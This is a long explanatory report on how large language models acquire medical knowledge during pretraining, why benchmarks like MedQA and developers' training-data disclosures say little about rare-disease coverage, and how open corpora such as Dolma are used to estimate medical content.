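# Judging what large language models know about medicine when their training data is undisclosed

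## Pretraining, medical knowledge and what outsiders cannot see

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A current model can usually say correctly which vitamins a patient with cystic fibrosis tends to lack, although no engineer gave it a table of diseases and vitamins. The association comes mostly from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents, called its corpus. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their corpora.

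Hospitals, regulators and patients therefore have to judge these models from the outside. They can question a model and grade its answers, but they mostly cannot check which medical documents it was trained on, how many covered a given disease, or how old they were. What can an outsider establish about a model's medical knowledge under these conditions, and does that justify relying on the model in patient care?

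### How a fact gets into the weights

Pretraining starts from web pages, scientific papers, books and other text, which engineers split into tokens (words or parts of words). The model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At each step, it takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) over the corpus. The formula has no term for medical knowledge or truth, but it is hard to predict how a sentence about cystic fibrosis and clotting will end without some information about the physiology, and over trillions of tokens the weights come to encode a great deal of such information.

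Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how a model learns and forgets single facts. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a model whose developers publish both its intermediate versions and its corpus, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a fortieth government of Mars. The probability of the correct completion jumped right after each passage, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model retains a fact when it encounters the fact again before losing the gain from earlier encounters. The version of OLMo with 7 billion weights gained more per encounter than the version with 1 billion, but a model late in pretraining gained no more than one near the start. Chang and colleagues suggest this pattern is a plausible reason why models do badly on facts that few documents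 mention. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) had already shown this effect in older models, whose accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of pretraining documents about it.

Some developers continue pretraining on medical text alone. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) lists 4.8 million full-text articles, or 75 billion tokens, for the research model PMC-LLaMA, and 15.7 million abstracts plus 38,000 clinical guidelines among the sources for another, Meditron. It cannot give such figures for the general-purpose Llama 2 and Llama 3 because Meta has not released their corpora. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) likewise lists "unknown" for Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but outsiders cannot search the documents used to train the models.

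### Why nobody can print the list

A drug database keeps each interaction in its own row, so a pharmacist can count and sort the rows and notice if one is missing. A language model doesn't store interactions in separate rows. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the layers that do most of the processing to a switchboard, because their weights connect internal patterns for one concept to internal patterns for another, and the same weights carry many connections at once.

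Researchers with access to a model's internals can see some of how it reaches a medical answer. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of papers on the inner workings of models, researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked for one other symptom to check, the model proposed visual disturbances. Internal patterns for preeclampsia were active, though the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, the model instead proposed loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct disorder. So the diagnosis was a step on the way to the answer, at least in this one textbook case.

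Nobody has this kind of picture for medicine as a whole. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) applied four methods to five models with downloadable weights and traced medical knowledge to ranges of layers. In Llama 3.3 70B, disease knowledge seemed to be in layers 0 to 5, or potentially 27 to 37. These ranges may help someone edit the model, but a geneticist can't use them to find out whether it contains anything about Leydig-cell hypoplasia.

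The other route is to prompt the model for as many facts as possible. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTKB v1.5*, asked GPT-4.1 for facts about a subject, then for facts about the names in its answers, and repeated this until they had 100 million statements, at a cost of $14,000. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested how reliable such lists are by running smaller crawls on narrow topics in June and July 2025. Ten identical runs of GPT-4.1-mini on ancient Babylon each produced roughly 1,700 names, but only about a third matched exactly from one run to another. Comparing names by meaning raised the match to 58%. Names too obscure to appear in Wikidata, a public database of facts, matched least, which is a problem for anyone hoping to list rare diseases this way. The crawl with Llama 4 Scout had not finished after 96 hours and had drifted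 off topic, with entries for Babylon that included Iraq's Central Bank, founded in 1947. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) separates things that share a name and lets users search the result, but it is still a record of what a model outputs when prompted.

A model's output is a poor guide to what its weights hold, and a wrong answer to one question is weak evidence that a fact is missing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It gave each model the passage that led up to each fact, and separately asked plain questions about the fact in several phrasings and in both directions. Given the passage, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts. They failed the plain questions on a quarter to a third of them without intermediate reasoning, and on 11–12% with it. When given multiple-choice options, models could also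 often recognise answers they had failed to produce unaided.

### Four sources of one right answer

A right answer is also ambiguous. The *MedQA* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, reproduces an exam-style question that shows why. A 27-year-old woman has a genetic disease caused by a mutation in a chloride transporter, and a history of chronic bronchitis. Her brother has had similar infections and is infertile. Which statement about a complication of vitamin deficiency is most likely true of her? The options are blood vessels growing into the cornea; confusion with paralysed eye muscles and unsteady gait; a deficiency that raw eggs make worse; and a prolonged prothrombin time (PT), meaning that the blood clots slowly.

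The answer is the prolonged prothrombin time (PT). The mutation points to cystic fibrosis, which impairs fat absorption. Vitamin K dissolves in fat, and the liver needs it to make clotting factors. A model could reach that answer in at least four ways.

| Source of the answer | How it leads to the prolonged PT | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts from pretraining | The weights link the mutation to cystic fibrosis, and cystic fibrosis to vitamin K, because many documents do | Few documents cover the disease, or they appeared after training ended |
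| Facts or habits from post-training | Practice on exam questions has tied this kind of patient description to this kind of answer | A real patient's history does not read like an exam question |
| Retrieval | The model looks up a review of cystic fibrosis and takes the point about vitamin K from it | Search is off, or returns a wrong or outdated document |
| Cues in the question | The other three options all describe a lack of some B vitamin, so the PT is the odd one out | Nobody supplies options |

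Post-training is later training that uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape how a model answers. It can add facts, but its effect on the model's habits matters at least as much here. Pretraining rewards plausible guesses. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude 3.5 Haiku had no information about the name Michael Batkin. When run as a plain text-completer, it finished a sentence about his sport with "pickleball". In its normal role as an assistant, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. If a doctor asks about an obscure syndrome missing from the model's weights, post-training may therefore determine whether the model replies that it has no information or produces a fluent invention.

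Retrieval means letting a model look up documents while it answers, so that it need not rely on memory alone. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) describes it as a more flexible alternative to further pretraining on biomedical text, which takes a lot of computing power and good data. It also makes scores harder to compare. A result that a product earned with search switched on gives no indication of how the underlying model performs in a hospital network that blocks outside connections. (How much retrieval helps with rare diseases is a matter for the section on diagnosis.)

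Cues are the least welcome of the four, and they are common. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) notes that models sometimes pick the right option even when key parts of the question are missing. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) withheld the options from twelve models in September 2026, and average accuracy on three question sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The whole fall shouldn't be attributed to cues. The cystic fibrosis question requires picking the true statement from several, so without them a model could reply correctly about vitamin A or D and still miss the official answer. Recalling a fact is also harder than recognising it, as Calderon and colleagues found. Still, the lower figure is closer to the clinical task, because clinicians aren't given four options to choose from.

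### Why rare diseases are the hard case

A rare disease affects fewer than one person in 2,000, and this report calls a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one in a million. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that there are over 7,000 rare diseases and that over 300 million people have one. Diagnosis takes four to eight years on average, partly because few clinicians have seen any given condition. A model with reliable knowledge of all these diseases would be valuable, but they are also where one would expect pretraining to work worst.

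Evaluators can check a model against three databases that experts maintain by hand. Orphanet is a European catalogue of rare diseases, with their genes, clinical features and prevalence. OMIM, launched in 1966, catalogues human genes and the inherited disorders linked to them. The Human Phenotype Ontology, published in 2008, is a standard vocabulary of phenotypes, which are observable clinical features such as short stature or seizures. Its companion annotations record which diseases show which features. All three databases have gaps. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) used 10,892 Orphanet entries, of which only 4,281 listed any phenotypes. The total depends on how finely the catalogue splits diseases into subtypes.

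There is also little text about rare diseases. Descriptions of patients appear mostly in case reports and small cohort studies, which Groza and colleagues describe as often scarce or behind paywalls. Authors also word the same feature in many ways, whereas a gene has one standard symbol that recurs across papers. Medical knowledge changes as new cases broaden the description of a disease and geneticists define new diseases every year, but the knowledge in a model's weights stops at a cutoff date. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) extracted facts from GPT-4o-mini and found that the number of facts tied to a year dropped suddenly between 2023 and 2024, in line with the model's stated cutoff. Without retrieval, a model has no information about a disease first described after its cutoff.

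Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their sample, and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Of the facts it held, it could directly recall only 63.3% from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-visited. Wikipedia is also an easy test, because a syndrome with four published case reports is far more obscure than most subjects that have an encyclopedia article.

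Groza and colleagues compared the features that six models listed for each disease with those in Orphanet. Agreement did not depend on how common the disease was, and they take this as evidence against the idea that models only reflect how often something appears on the web. I would not conclude that much from it, because what a model learns in pretraining should depend on how many documents discuss a disease, not how many patients have it. A condition with a few dozen known patients can have a large literature if studying it revealed what a gene does. Exact agreement was also low for all six models, which left little room for common diseases to score higher than rare ones.

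### MedQA and the 96%

Most claims about medical knowledge rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which is much easier to run than a disease-by-disease check. Developers most often report MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) traces these questions to medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The usual version has 1,273 four-option test questions in English, in the style of the US licensing examination.

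Nananukul and Kejriwal report that OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2% in 2022, just above the pass mark of 60%. By their account, GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached about 86% in 2023, close to the 87% they cite for human experts. In their own runs in September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna tied at 94.7%. A month later, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) measured 96.86% for GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting, without retrieval, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They also flagged 108 questions that may refer to a missing image. Dropping those questions raised the top score only to 96.91%, so missing images do not account for the remaining errors.

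Vals AI has stopped running MedQA on new models and archived it as saturated, meaning that scores are clustered too near the top to distinguish one model from another. In its final table, from April 2026, the 2024 model o1 ranks first at 96.52%, a fraction of a point ahead of GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Command R+ scored 2.65%, far below the roughly 25% expected from blind guessing. Vals AI notes that the model struggled with the required answer format and occasionally left out the letter of its answer. Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.3% in the same table but 89.9% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's runs. The two tests used different selections of questions, but a gap that wide probably has more to do with how the testers ran the model or read its answers than with its medical knowledge.

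Saturation is also specific to this benchmark. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the best models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for experts. On PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe answer based on a study's abstract, the best score has barely changed since 2023.

*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) argues that a health system cannot use a headline accuracy figure such as 96% to answer any of the questions it would need to ask before deploying a model. Freyer and colleagues are almost as critical of their own test. Each case comes with only four options to choose from, each question is written as if the facts given are enough to decide, and nobody knows how many of the questions, public since 2020, were in the models' training data. The test also cannot cover most rare diseases, since more than 5,700 would go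 untested even if each of its 1,273 questions dealt with a different one, which is not the case.

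## Reading what the developer discloses about training data

Someone choosing a model for a clinic can start with what its developer has published. Most large developers issue a system card or model card with each release, which describes the model, its tests and its known limits. European Union law has also required a separate public summary of training content since August 2025. A clinical reader would want to learn from these documents which medical sources the developer used, how much of the corpus was medical, how recent the text is, and whether the developer removed test questions such as MedQA's. Developers of the leading commercial models usually disclose only the date of the text, and even that needs to be interpreted with some care.

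### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, the top range on the form. It names one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The form asks for the most relevant websites, but OpenAI lists types of site instead, such as academic, research and patent repositories, government resources and document-sharing services. The summary does not mention medicine. PubMed, the US index of biomedical abstracts, could fall under "academic", but that category could also cover archives in other fields, such as physics.

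Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than 200 pages long but covers the sources of the training data in about a paragraph, describing them as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It later reports scores on HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 health conversations, without saying there whether the training data included them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, is slightly more specific. It names Common Crawl, the platforms GitHub and Hugging Face, and "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books. It also lists kinds of website, including software documentation, reference sites and maths sites, but no medical ones.

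Google names no dataset at all for the Gemini 3 Pro family. In the field for large public datasets, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has only a description of sectors ("educational, government, legal, and research"), and the field for websites has nearly the same text. This one document covers at least eight models. Google's model cards don't fill the gap, because newer cards often refer back to older ones: for training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) sends the reader to an earlier model. (Gemini 4 Argon, which is newer, has its own entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.)

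Stated knowledge cutoffs are less precise than they look. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, but in its EU summary the company reports collecting some data as late as August. Anthropic gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 in its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card but says the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, which it doesn't name. A cardiologist therefore can't tell from the card whether the model has seen a guideline from late 2025. And if geneticists first described a disease a month before one of these cutoffs, very few documents about it would have existed by then.

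For rare diseases, the passages about paywalls matter most, because many case reports are behind paywalls. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their crawlers do not get around paywalls. But OpenAI also has partnerships that may give it access to non-public archives, and Anthropic has licensed text from rightsholders. Neither company names a publisher in its summary, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model trained on full case reports from subscription journals or only on their free abstracts. OpenAI also uses synthetic text to fill in domains where specialised data is scarce. Those domains might include rare diseases, or they might be unrelated ones such as uncommon programming languages. If they do include rare diseases, an older model's mistakes about them could end up in the newer model's training data.

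### MedGemma and OLMo

MedGemma is a set of medical models that Google built on Gemma 3, a general model whose weights anyone can download. *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lists the medical text the team used, with the number of examples from each source. The team used 182,806 questions from MedMCQA, 9,275 from MedQA, and about 6,400 from five smaller sets. A larger model wrote another 200,000 synthetic questions, each after seeing five real ones as examples. The team then trained MedGemma on the larger model's answers.

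This is far more than OpenAI or Anthropic disclose, but nearly all of it is practice questions for post-training. The team added no further medical text during pretraining because it considered Gemma 3's mixture already large and general. Most of what MedGemma learned from articles about, say, Leydig-cell hypoplasia must therefore come from Gemma 3's corpus or indirectly from the larger model. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* describes the Gemma corpus as "a large corpus of text and code data". Google thus gives the most detailed medical disclosure of any large company, but it discloses almost as little as the others about the medical text used in pretraining.

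A detailed list of training data lets outsiders ask precise questions, which they can't do for GPT-6 Astra. Sellergren and colleagues write that they used the training portions of the question sets, but their count for PubMedQA is 1,000, the size of that benchmark's whole expert-labelled set, including the 500 test questions. They may still not have trained on the test questions. The examples could have come from PubMedQA's much larger machine-labelled portion, or the table could give the size of the dataset rather than the number of examples used. Google could easily clarify this.

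Google also warns in MedGemma's model card that its pretraining data may have included related medical information, and advises developers to validate the model on non-public data. Google adds that MedGemma's outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment.

The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI has made the training corpus of its OLMo models public. The first version mixed Common Crawl pages with code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, old books and Wikipedia. An outsider can download the text, count the documents that mention a disease, or search for the exact wording of a MedQA question.

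| Model | Sources named | Medical share stated | Cut-off date | Test-set filtering reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Common Crawl | No | 30 April 2026 | Not in the EU summary |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | None in the system card's data description | No | June 2026 | Not beside the health scores |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | None in the EU summary | No | January 2025 | Not in the EU summary |
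| MedGemma 1 (2025) | Medical datasets, but not Gemma 3's text | No | None in the model card | Training portions only, with a warning about contamination |
| OLMo | The whole corpus | Outsiders can estimate it | Varies by version | Outsiders can check |

Developers can also get their own disclosures wrong. In the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic originally stated that it had trained only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It then corrected this to say that it had also trained on the public test puzzles, and replaced the published scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not trained on. The correction is to Anthropic's credit, but no outsider could have confirmed the error without the corpus.

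### How the disclosures score

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin grade the EU summaries for transparency and usefulness. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* counts 80 summaries, and another 46 models that seem to need one but have none that the researchers could find. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model, has an A and an A+. The lab's *Enforcement day is here!* (August 2026) reported that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl had not identified the version. The archive changes with each crawl, so knowing the version would at least let an outsider look up which medical pages were available to the developer.

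These grades do not measure how well a summary describes medical content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the law's purpose as transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. A summary could be very useful to a publisher without giving a clinician any idea how much of the corpus deals with metabolic disease.

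The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on many kinds of disclosure. The average in the latest edition, from December 2025, was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was among the weakest areas. Google scored 0 on an item about which of its products supplied the most user data for training, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the Claude 4 system card on how Anthropic acquires data, and that card has the same "proprietary mix" wording as the card for Fable 5.1. IBM scored highest, with 95, but its Granite 4.1 and 4.2 are on the Dublin lab's list of models with no EU summary, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular document exists.

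### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. The European Commission states in its notice on the template that the aim is transparency about training data, including text protected by law. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that providers must list the websites that supplied the most data, but another firm, Slaughter and May, notes that the template requires less detail on licensed data.

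Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025 the campaign group Open Future complained, in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without meaningful summaries. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on 2 August 2026, and the Dublin lab reports that the office is now investigating. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* explains that the office can verify whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether specific content was in the training data. The template also has no field for medical content, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning medicine.

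California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect at the start of 2026, requires developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. This law doesn't require them to describe medical coverage either. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions.

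A US health department rule known as HTI-1 requires disclosures closer to what a clinician wants to know. Since January 2025, vendors of certified electronic health record software have had to give users "source attributes" for the predictive decision-support tools they supply. These include how the tool's developer selected the training data, how well the data represent different groups of patients, and how relevant they are to the setting where clinicians will use the tool. But the rule puts this duty on the record-software vendor, and a vendor that builds on GPT-6 Astra has no obvious way to see OpenAI's corpus. The rule also doesn't cover a doctor's use of a chatbot in a browser. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping the source-attribute requirements, so a buyer should check whether that change has become final before relying on these disclosures.

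### Reasons for holding back

Developers regard their choice of data as a trade secret, with some reason. Working out which text makes a model better is expensive, and a detailed list would help rivals copy the result. But a rival would probably gain little from learning that, for example, 3% of the text was medical. NVIDIA competes in the same market, and the Dublin lab gave it a B for transparency for its Nemotron 3 models.

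Copyright is probably a bigger obstacle. Under the EU rules, rightsholders have to prove that a developer used their work, and the Law Society of Ireland points out that public disclosure may expose developers to lawsuits. Naming a medical publisher as a source could give that publisher the proof it needs. This explains why developers don't name their sources, but a hospital still has to decide whether to use the model, and the developer's legal risk doesn't make an undocumented model any safer for patients.

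Privacy is a good reason not to release some of the raw text. OpenAI and Anthropic train on some of their users' conversations, subject to settings and opt-outs, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses. MedGemma's training data include licensed images from real patients, with identifying details removed. Developers may also have reason to keep private test questions secret, because other developers could train on them. Despite both concerns, a developer can still report how many MedQA questions it found in its corpus, since those questions are already public. Open Future argues in *AI Act training data transparency for GPAI models* (2024) that access to training data and transparency about its sources are essential for accountability.

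Publishing counts by disease would avoid most of these problems. A developer could search its corpus for every disease name and synonym in Orphanet and publish the number of documents that mention each disease. It would not have to name any website, author or patient. For ultra-rare diseases it might have to leave out user conversations, because even a count of one could point to a person. The EU summaries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3 Pro contain no such counts.

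### What a full list would leave open

Suppose OpenAI did name the websites it took training data from, and the list included PubMed Central, the US archive of millions of free full-text biomedical articles. A geneticist would still not know whether OpenAI had collected the four published reports on a particular syndrome, or kept them after filtering. OpenAI removes duplicates and text it judges to be low quality, and a filter designed for ordinary web pages might well discard a terse case report or a table of mutations.

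Even a list of every document would not show how often each one was used in training. Developers give some sources more weight than others and may repeat them several times. When Google retrained the part of MedGemma that processes images, it had more than 33 million medical image-text pairs but gave them only 2% of the weight in the training mix. In a later stage, medical images made up 10% of the mix and were repeated about five times. A reader could not work out these figures from the size of the datasets.

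A model may also fail to retain what it learned from a document. Chang and colleagues found that facts fade between encounters, so a model could retain one syndrome better than another with the same number of documents, depending on how those documents were spread through training. If a developer disclosed that 40 documents in its corpus mention a syndrome, a clinician would have some reason to expect that the model had learned something about it, but would still have to test whether it could list the syndrome's features correctly.

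## Estimating medical content from open training corpora

Researchers use Dolma, the public corpus of the early OLMo models, and a few similar collections as stand-ins for undisclosed training corpora. Anyone can count the documents about Leydig-cell hypoplasia in Dolma, for example, but nobody outside OpenAI can count them in GPT-6 Astra's corpus. The other collections include C4, a filtered portion of Common Crawl; RedPajama, an open attempt to recreate the corpus of Meta's first LLaMA models from their published recipe; and the Pile, which combines 22 mostly English sources. *Diagnosing our datasets* puts Dolma at 2.3 trillion tokens, RedPajama at 1.2 trillion and C4 at 0.15 trillion.

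These corpora are too big to read, and the newer ones come with no summary of their contents. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, had a large model label web pages by topic, trained a small classifier to copy its labels, and ran the classifier over 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text. Health is one of their 24 topics. These labels help someone find the medical pages, but a geneticist who wants to know about one syndrome needs a keyword search. The tool What's In My Big Data? (WIMBD) counts and retrieves the documents that contain one or more given terms, and Infini-gram counts words and phrases.

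### Where the frequency finding comes from

The case for counting rests on *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal and colleagues, which counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these were documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts were noisy. In a hand check of 300 documents, a third contained the answer and another 27% had some relevant information.

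Human annotators who could read the supporting text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which is evidence that the pattern isn't due to obscure questions being harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, and fell most on the ones with many documents to remove. Removing the documents cut C4 by about 30% and shortened training accordingly, which probably caused a small part of the drop. The experiment is still much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation.

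When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question, the number that mentioned only the subject was no longer related to accuracy. This matters for rare diseases such as Leydig-cell hypoplasia. To estimate whether a model can link the disease to a particular feature, the relevant count is of documents that mention both. Developers could publish counts by disease alone without naming a source, but these would be a coarser guide.

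One of the paper's forecasts now looks wrong. Extrapolating from BLOOM, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match people on poorly documented questions. Calderon and colleagues later found that Gemini 3 Pro held nearly all the obscure Wikipedia facts they tested. Although the two tests differ, this result suggests that developers have found more efficient ways to make models retain such facts.

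### Counting an abbreviation

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal applied this method to medicine in *Diagnosing our datasets*. They chose abbreviations from hospital notes because a program can search for both the short form and its expansion. Their test, MedLingo, has 100 abbreviations from the discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a database of records from a single hospital. The model reads a short note-style phrase and has to say what the abbreviation stands for.

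The first step is to count the documents that contain both the abbreviation and its expansion. Some of these will be irrelevant: a page can discuss cancer and also give a California address, so that "CA" means the state. The team therefore drew up to 500 of the documents and had GPT-4o judge whether each one used the abbreviation in its clinical sense. They then scaled up:

estimated documents = (clinical uses in sample ÷ sample size) × all documents with both terms

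With invented numbers, if 20,000 documents contain "CA" and "cancer", and GPT-4o finds the clinical sense in 100 of 500, the estimate is 4,000.

This misses documents whose authors write "fx" for fracture and never spell it out. For MedLingo, the team made a second estimate in the same way from all documents containing the abbreviation, with or without the expansion, and kept the larger of the two:

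N = max(f₁ × documents with both terms, f₂ × documents with the abbreviation)

where f₁ and f₂ are the clinical shares in the two samples.

The table below shows some of the results. The corpus columns show estimated numbers of documents, while the last column shows the total number of uses in the discharge notes.

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama | Uses in hospital notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
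| MMM | moist mucous membranes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 168,801 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 0 | 0 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 193 | 216 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 44,439 | 49,898 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 29,267 | 82,529 | 1,824 |

"AVSS" means the patient has no fever and that pulse, blood pressure and breathing are steady. Doctors at this hospital wrote it 10,766 times, but only about 12 documents in Dolma use it, seven of them from commercial health sites. Every model in the study except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. Glioblastoma, a brain cancer, shows the reverse pattern because researchers publish a great deal about it but few patients have it.

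Across all 100 abbreviations, the rank correlation between counts in Dolma and counts in the notes was 0.15, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.) A hospital therefore can't assume that a model has often seen the terms its staff write every day. The notes came from intensive care at one hospital, so the exact figure may differ elsewhere.

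### How well the counts predict accuracy

The team mainly used an older test called CASI to measure correlations with accuracy. It has 5,887 snippets from clinical notes and 147 pairs of abbreviation and meaning. Across four models and three corpora, the correlation between the estimated number of relevant documents and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72. With raw counts, before GPT-4o filtered out irrelevant documents, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.66.

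A model's own corpus did not predict its accuracy better than the others did. Flan-T5, from the family trained on C4, had a correlation of 0.64 with C4 and 0.65 with Dolma. LLaMA 7B had a correlation of 0.56 with RedPajama, the copy of its own corpus, and 0.64 with Dolma. The RedPajama estimates were rougher because its search index went offline during the study and the team had to borrow the clinical shares from the other two corpora. But the most likely reason is that all three corpora draw on much the same web. This overlap is encouraging for anyone who wants to use Dolma as a stand-in for a hidden corpus, but it also makes the correlation weak evidence of what any particular model was trained on, since a count in Dolma partly measures how common a term is online.

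Larger models needed fewer documents to get an abbreviation right. About 844 documents in RedPajama use "AMA" for advanced maternal age. The LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights never got this meaning right, while the 33-billion model did so 77% of the time and the 65-billion model 94% of the time. Ambiguity can matter more than frequency. More than 167,000 documents use "OP" for "operative", but the largest LLaMA model still got it right only 40% of the time, presumably because "OP" has many other meanings.

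On MedLingo, LLaMA 65B scored 71%, Llama 3.3 70B scored 83% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96%. All three are now several generations old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of three models that graded the answers, although people settled any disagreement. A clinician should check the answer key before anyone reuses the test, because the sample question printed in the paper expands "creat" as "creatine", but the blood test measures creatinine.

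GPT-4o sorted the Dolma documents by type, and research publications were the largest group, with a median share of 46% for the CASI abbreviations and 33% for MedLingo's. The mix varied a lot between terms. Patient forums supplied 61% of the documents for "Abx" (antibiotics), while medical dictionaries and encyclopedias supplied 47% for "EOMI". A developer who kept only journal articles would lose most of the text that explains how clinicians write. The effect could differ for rare diseases, since descriptions of patients with them appear mainly in journals.

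### How far counting gets on MedQA

If document counts predict accuracy, a program that only counts might perform like a medical model. Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a program in *Counting Clues* and tested it on 719 five-option MedQA questions about the most likely diagnosis.

One question describes a 35-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse after exercise. GPT-4o first reduces the description to five short clues, without choosing an answer. The program then looks up how often each possible diagnosis appears in the corpus, and how often it appears within 1,000 tokens of each clue. Its score for a diagnosis d is

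S(d) = Σ log(C(d, xᵢ) + 0.001) − (k − 1) × log(C(d) + 0.001)

where C(d, xᵢ) is the number of times the diagnosis appears near clue xᵢ, C(d) is the number of times it appears at all, and k is the number of clues. The 0.001 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. This is a naive Bayes calculation, meaning that it treats the clues as independent of one another once the diagnosis is fixed.

The subtraction keeps well-known diseases from always ranking first. In RedPajama, muscle weakness appears near multiple sclerosis about 27,000 times and near polymyositis, a muscle disease, about 13,000 times. Multiple sclerosis still ranked last because it appears so often in every context, and myasthenia gravis, the correct answer, ranked first.

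With counts from Dolma, the program got 46.7% of the questions right, while OLMo 7B Instruct, a model trained on Dolma, got 44.1%. With counts from RedPajama it got 44.5%, against 47.0% for LLaMA 65B. Blind guessing would give 20%. (Dolma's documented sources do not include MedQA, though copies of its questions could have arrived with ordinary web pages, which is a matter for the section on leaked test questions.)

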